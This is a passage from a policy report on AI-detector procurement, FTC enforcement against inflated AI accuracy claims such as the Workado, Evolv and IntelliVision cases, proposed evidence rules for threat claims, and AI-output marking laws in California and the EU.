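Small buyers can do much more together. Twenty colleges that each contributed 30 old essays would have the 600 they need for a cap of 0.5%. They would need permission to share results, because some sellers' standard terms prohibit it. In Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026), Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London goes further and suggests that a group of universities build its own detector. That would give universities control of the data, but they would still need an independent test, since they too might overrate a product they had paid to develop.

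Joint pressure from British higher education bodies has already changed one seller's plans. Turnitin intended to introduce new license terms on July 14, 2026, covering how it processes student work with AI tools, but paused the change after the bodies intervened the day before. By July 23 it had confirmed that there would be no new terms in the coming academic year, as Piatt (2026) reports in *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes*. The University of Southampton still decided to leave Turnitin because the company intended to revisit the changes the following year. Turnitin denies using student work to train its writing tool, Clarity, but says it may use anonymized submissions to improve its detection software.

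Published audits would help small buyers most. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular audits, similar to bank stress tests, and Chicago Booth Review's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* repeats the recommendation. Until such audits exist, a small college can look for a recent outside test that names the version the college would buy.

Current university guidance mostly covers how to use a detector's score. Idaho State University's *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty* tells instructors that the detector may be wrong and that they need other grounds to act against a student. Washington State endorses no detector. Davis refers instructors to the University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach, which separates assessments that are secure against AI from those that are not. A college that secures its most important assessments has less need for a detector on the rest.

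Some small buyers may do best to buy nothing. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) announced the end of its entire Turnitin license, citing budget, privacy, equity and doubts about how well the software works now that students have AI. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told CalMatters that colleges would probably get more from training teachers and explaining to students how they may use AI. Similarly, a small company worried about AI attacks could do the routine security work that the NCSC recommends.

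## What regulators have done and can do

A small college that can't test a detector or negotiate its contract has to rely on advertising law. In the United States, a company must have evidence for a factual claim about its product before it makes the claim, a requirement lawyers call substantiation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule, and in 2025 it did so against Workado, an Arizona company that sold an AI-text detector.

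### The Workado case

Workado advertised that its detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. It said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. From September 2023 it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. In one advertisement, Workado presented false positives as a strength and claimed that the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

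According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor trained the model behind the product. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly checked marketing copy, but the company never tested the detector on that kind of text. Workado took the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic writing.

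The students had also published much worse results on other writing. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC confused these two figures when it announced the case. It gave the detector's accuracy on general text as 53%, and one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The law firm Crowell & Moring repeated the figure in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). But a coin toss would also flag half of all human texts. If the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones, and it was a poor detector mainly because it missed AI text.

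The FTC proposed a settlement with Workado in April 2025 and made it final on August 21. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which lasts 20 years, the company may make a claim about how well a detector works only if the claim isn't misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it each time it makes the claim. It must also keep its test records, email its subscribers about the settlement and file compliance reports.

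Workado paid nothing under the order, although each later violation could cost it up to $53,088. If 1,000 customers had subscribed for a year, they would have paid $588,000, all of which Workado could have kept.

The FTC has limited power to recover such money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its main route to federal court to get refunds in ordinary deception cases, a limit that *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) discusses. The FTC can still win an order in its own administrative proceedings and then file a second case in court, but this is slow. A seller caught exaggerating for the first time therefore risks mostly legal fees and bad publicity.

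### What counts as evidence

The order defines competent and reliable evidence as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. It doesn't specify how many texts a test needs, what kind they should be or which AI models should write them, and it doesn't require separate figures for false positives and misses. Crowell & Moring says that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing.

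These gaps leave room for flattering accuracy figures. Suppose Workado's detector wrongly flags 4% of human texts and catches 53% of AI texts. It is about 75% accurate on a test set that is half AI-written. The same detector is about 94% accurate on a set that is only 5% AI-written. The FTC could argue that advertising the 94% figure would be misleading, but the definition of evidence doesn't settle whether it would be.

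The record-keeping rules require Workado to document the mix of texts in each test, where they came from and why they suit the way customers will use the product. It must also record what it did to keep training texts out of the test, since failing to exclude them is a weakness in many tests of text detectors. The FTC could use these records to spot a test set that makes the product look better than it is, but buyers have no right to see them.

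The FTC may have intended to give buyers more information than the order requires. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The order contains no such duty, although it still refers to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". It isn't clear whether the FTC dropped the provision deliberately or left it out by mistake.

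Two advocacy groups asked the FTC for stronger terms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2025), and the Center for AI and Digital Policy both wanted independent tests of Workado's detector. The second group also wanted Workado to publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC refused both groups' requests, saying the order already dealt with the problem. Publication would have cost Workado little and would have let customers and rivals look for mistakes that the FTC may never have time to find.

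The FTC's order requires Workado's evidence for its accuracy claims to be timely, so a test on the AI models of 2024 would probably not support a claim about those of 2026. But the company can also comply by making no claims about accuracy, so CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* goes too far in interpreting the order as requiring Workado to retest and update its software every time it makes a claim.

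### Evolv, IntelliVision and later cases

The FTC had already acted against two sellers of other AI products in late 2024. One of them, Evolv, makes AI weapon scanners that more than 800 American schools used. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv's customers faced the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms as a school that lowers a text detector's threshold.

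The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' ability to detect weapons or their false alarm rate. It also let some schools cancel contracts that would otherwise have tied them to Evolv for years. Holyoak objected that this provision was effectively a refund, which the FTC had no power to order. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, thought the provision was lawful because it stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts the company had won by misleading schools.

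Many schools apparently stayed with Evolv after the FTC acted against the company, according to Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, although it also discloses that an affiliated fund had invested in Evolv's shares. Evolv told the BBC that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". Schools may have agreed, or they may have had nothing ready to replace the scanners.

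IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it advertised as among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that it had no adequate evidence for these claims. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision is stricter than Workado's in one way, because it requires testing, while Workado's accepts "tests, analyses, research, studies, or other evidence". The IntelliVision order also covers claims about differences between groups. A similar term for text detectors could require a seller to have evidence on people writing in a second language before claiming that its product treats them fairly.

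The FTC has kept bringing cases over false claims about AI, often called AI washing. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 since 2024. That count may be low, since *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) mentions more than a dozen cases in 2025 alone. Seven of the last eight cases DLA Piper counted involved claims made to other businesses, which matters for detectors and security products because most of their buyers are schools and companies.

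In one of these cases, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices and target ads. The FTC alleged that the firms had no such technology and were reselling email lists. The three firms settled for a total of $930,000 in May 2026, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August. The smaller firms faced an additional charge for supplying Cox with misleading marketing material, so a detector company could be liable for a false accuracy figure it gives its resellers.

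Even a large judgment may produce little money. CFO Dive reports that the FTC won an $18 million judgment against Air AI for making deceptive claims to small businesses, but the company's operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford more.

According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has also cut back on cases about what AI products actually do, but it still pursues companies that lie about them. The FTC is therefore unlikely to take an interest when a school wrongly punishes students because of an honestly advertised detector.

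### Why threat claims are harder to reach

All these cases concern performance claims. The FTC could compare Workado's advertisement with test results, but no test can show what share of last year's attacks used AI. Threat claims often appear in reports and surveys that don't offer anything for sale. American courts let the government ban misleading advertisements but give much stronger protection to statements about matters of public concern.

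Regulators can still act against some false warnings. In 2019 Office Depot and a software supplier paid $35 million to settle FTC charges that, to sell repairs, they had told customers their computers showed signs of malware regardless of what the scan found. An expert could check a claim about one customer's computer, but a claim that AI attacks are rising around the world is much harder to disprove.

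Some warnings also contain performance claims. A vendor that says only AI can stop AI attackers is claiming that its kind of product works and that others don't. So is a vendor that describes a new type of attack that nobody else can detect. Under existing law, the FTC could ask for evidence of either claim.

### Extending the evidence rule to threat claims

In the payment model described earlier, threat claims raise what buyers will pay, just as performance claims do. It seems inconsistent to require sellers to have evidence for claims about how much of the danger their products remove, but not for claims about how great the danger is.

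A narrow extension would cover specific figures about the past or present in material that promotes a product. The seller would need to hold evidence for the figure and state what it had counted. Forecasts and independent research would be exempt. Applied to five claims discussed earlier, such a rule would probably have these results:

| Claim | Who made it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated financial fraud amounts to $10.5 trillion | Neural Defend, in a conference profile | The company would need a source, and a credible one seems unlikely to exist |
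| Phishing emails rose by 1,265% | SlashNext, in a press release | Allowed if its own counts support it |
| 73% say AI threats have a significant impact on their organization | Darktrace, from a survey | Allowed as a statement of what people said |
| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | A paper by MIT and Safe Security authors | Exempt unless a seller used it in promotion |
| AI was behind 31% of breaches | Journalists | Exempt |

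The rule would probably have stopped only one of the five. It wouldn't apply to the most influential errors, which came from researchers and journalists. SlashNext could also keep using a figure that may be true of its own data but misleading about phishing in general.

A broader rule would catch more, but it would make the government judge disputed questions. Critics might respond as they did to a policy on a different kind of speech that the FTC proposed in July 2026. Under that policy, AI developers who steered chatbots' answers toward goals that users didn't expect would probably be deceiving their customers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, reply that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, adds that the proposal doesn't identify a single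 false advertisement or deceived consumer.

The second complaint would be weaker against a rule on threat claims, because there are plenty of bad figures to cite. But the first would become stronger as the rule moved from advertisements to research reports. Nobody has a good estimate of the number of AI attacks, and the FTC would need its own to decide whether a report had overstated it.

A broad rule could also discourage useful warnings. Only Anthropic could have published its study of 832 banned accounts, and no law required it to. If every figure carried a legal risk, the company's lawyers might advise it to publish nothing, and the public would lose reassuring findings along with alarming ones. Early warnings would be the most likely to go unpublished, because they rest on the fewest cases. Under the narrow rule, a detector company that had seen a dozen AI-written stories in 2022 could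 safely have said so, but a cautious lawyer might still have removed the statement.

The narrow rule therefore seems worth having, but its benefits would be modest. Industry self-regulation could achieve some of them without a new law. The National Advertising Division, which reviews American advertisements, already objects when companies base productivity claims on users' impressions rather than measurements, Fleischaker reports. It could also object when a vendor uses a survey of worried security chiefs to show how common AI attacks are. Its decisions aren't binding, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers cite them.

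### Public tests, counts and disclosure

Public testing lets buyers check performance claims that they can't test themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition software and publishes the results. IntelliVision claimed its software was among the most accurate, but it ranked outside the top 100, according to Mondaq's *Face Value*. Buyers could have found this in the NIST results before the FTC acted.

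EPIC argues that independent testing is necessary because the average consumer can't check an AI company's claims. This is too sweeping for text detectors, which a college can test on its old essays, but it is a good argument for independently testing security products and deepfake detectors used on phone calls. EPIC also cites software for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, which a company marketed as 76% to 83% accurate. A later study of 27,000 patients put the figure at 63% and found that the software had missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

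A NIST-style program for detectors could fill gaps in the evidence by including Turnitin, using thousands of genuine photographs instead of a few dozen, and testing audio over real phone lines. It should keep its test material private and report false positives and misses separately. Vendors withdrew from MITRE's voluntary security tests, but a government could require any company that sells to public schools or agencies to have a published result.

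An official list of tested products would also expose false claims of government approval. The BBC found that Evolv had wrongly claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology.

Government tests can check some threat claims too. The UK's AI Security Institute showed that OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking abilities had a basis in fact. But the institute's tests measure what AI can do, and finding out how often criminals use it requires counting real attacks.

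The FBI now counts complaints that mention AI, but that count depends on what victims notice. A better count would have investigators sort attacks into three groups: AI use shown, AI use ruled out, and unknown. If investigators found AI in 50 of 1,000 attacks, ruled it out in 250 and couldn't tell in 700, the true share of attacks that used AI could be anywhere from 5% to 75%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to refute a claim of 80%, and it would show how much was unknown.

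Disclosure of funding helps readers decide which claims to check. The MIT ransomware paper didn't disclose Safe Security's funding or the company's board ties to MIT. Hunterbrook's note about its affiliate's shares in Evolv is a better model because readers learn of the interest alongside the claim. Disclosure wouldn't have corrected the ransomware paper's arithmetic, though, and it may lead readers to dismiss a sound study because a vendor paid for it.

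### Rules for accusing people

None of these remedies helps a student accused on the basis of a detector's score. One possible model is a California law, signed in September 2026, that prohibits employers from relying solely on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

A similar rule for schools would be easy to satisfy on paper. It might not have protected Orion Newby, since Adelphi University said Turnitin's score wasn't its only evidence. Washington State University already had such a rule, but instructors kept bringing cases that broke it.

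More specific rights for students would probably do more good. Regulators could require a school to tell the student which detector and version it used and what evidence it has of the error rate on similar work. They could also require the school to consider drafts and conflicting results, and to let someone who did not make the original decision hear the appeal, which Adelphi failed to do. These rules would make each accusation slower and more expensive to pursue, so schools might drop weak cases but also some good ones.

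### Laws that require AI output to be marked

Marking laws require AI companies to label what their systems produce. A free tool can then check for the label instead of estimating from the pixels or words whether AI produced them.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the act required large AI providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for checking whether their own systems had made or altered a file. The act didn't cover text. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation.

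The legislature amended the act within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, enacted on September 30 with immediate effect, extends the act to any generative AI system that the public can use in California, not just those with more than a million monthly users. The amendment also renames the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The new name is more accurate, because the tool looks for a mark and doesn't judge whether an unmarked picture is real.

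The European Union's rule is broader. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text as well as images, video and audio in a machine-readable form, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. The requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

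These laws should reduce the need for detectors where people don't try to hide their use of AI. A newspaper that receives a marked image can identify it as AI-generated for free, with much less risk of a false positive. But someone who wants to deceive can remove the mark or use a model whose developer ignores the law. A phone call may not carry the mark, so banks will need another way to recognize cloned voices.

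Marking can also make a detector's remaining flags less reliable. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 images, 100 of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine images. It correctly flags 90 images and wrongly flags 9, so 9% of its flags are wrong. If 60 of the fakes carry marks and the newspaper removes them first, the detector correctly flags 36 of the other 40 but still wrongly flags 9 genuine images. The newspaper now catches 96 fakes instead of 90, but 20% of the detector's flags are wrong. The unmarked fakes may also be harder to detect, because a larger share of them come from people trying to avoid being caught.

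Text marks are especially fragile. A hidden label in a file disappears when a student copies the words into a new document. A provider can instead make its model favor certain words in a pattern that software can recognize, but paraphrasing weakens the pattern. Article 50 will therefore probably affect schools less than it affects newsrooms, and it poses little threat to sellers of text detectors.

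From January 2028, California's law will require makers of cameras and recorders to let users include information about a file's origin when they capture it. This may be the most useful part of the law for people with genuine recordings. Someone who films an assault could offer evidence that the recording came from her camera, instead of relying on a detector to show that it's real. But older recordings don't have this information, and its absence shouldn't count as evidence that a recording is fake.
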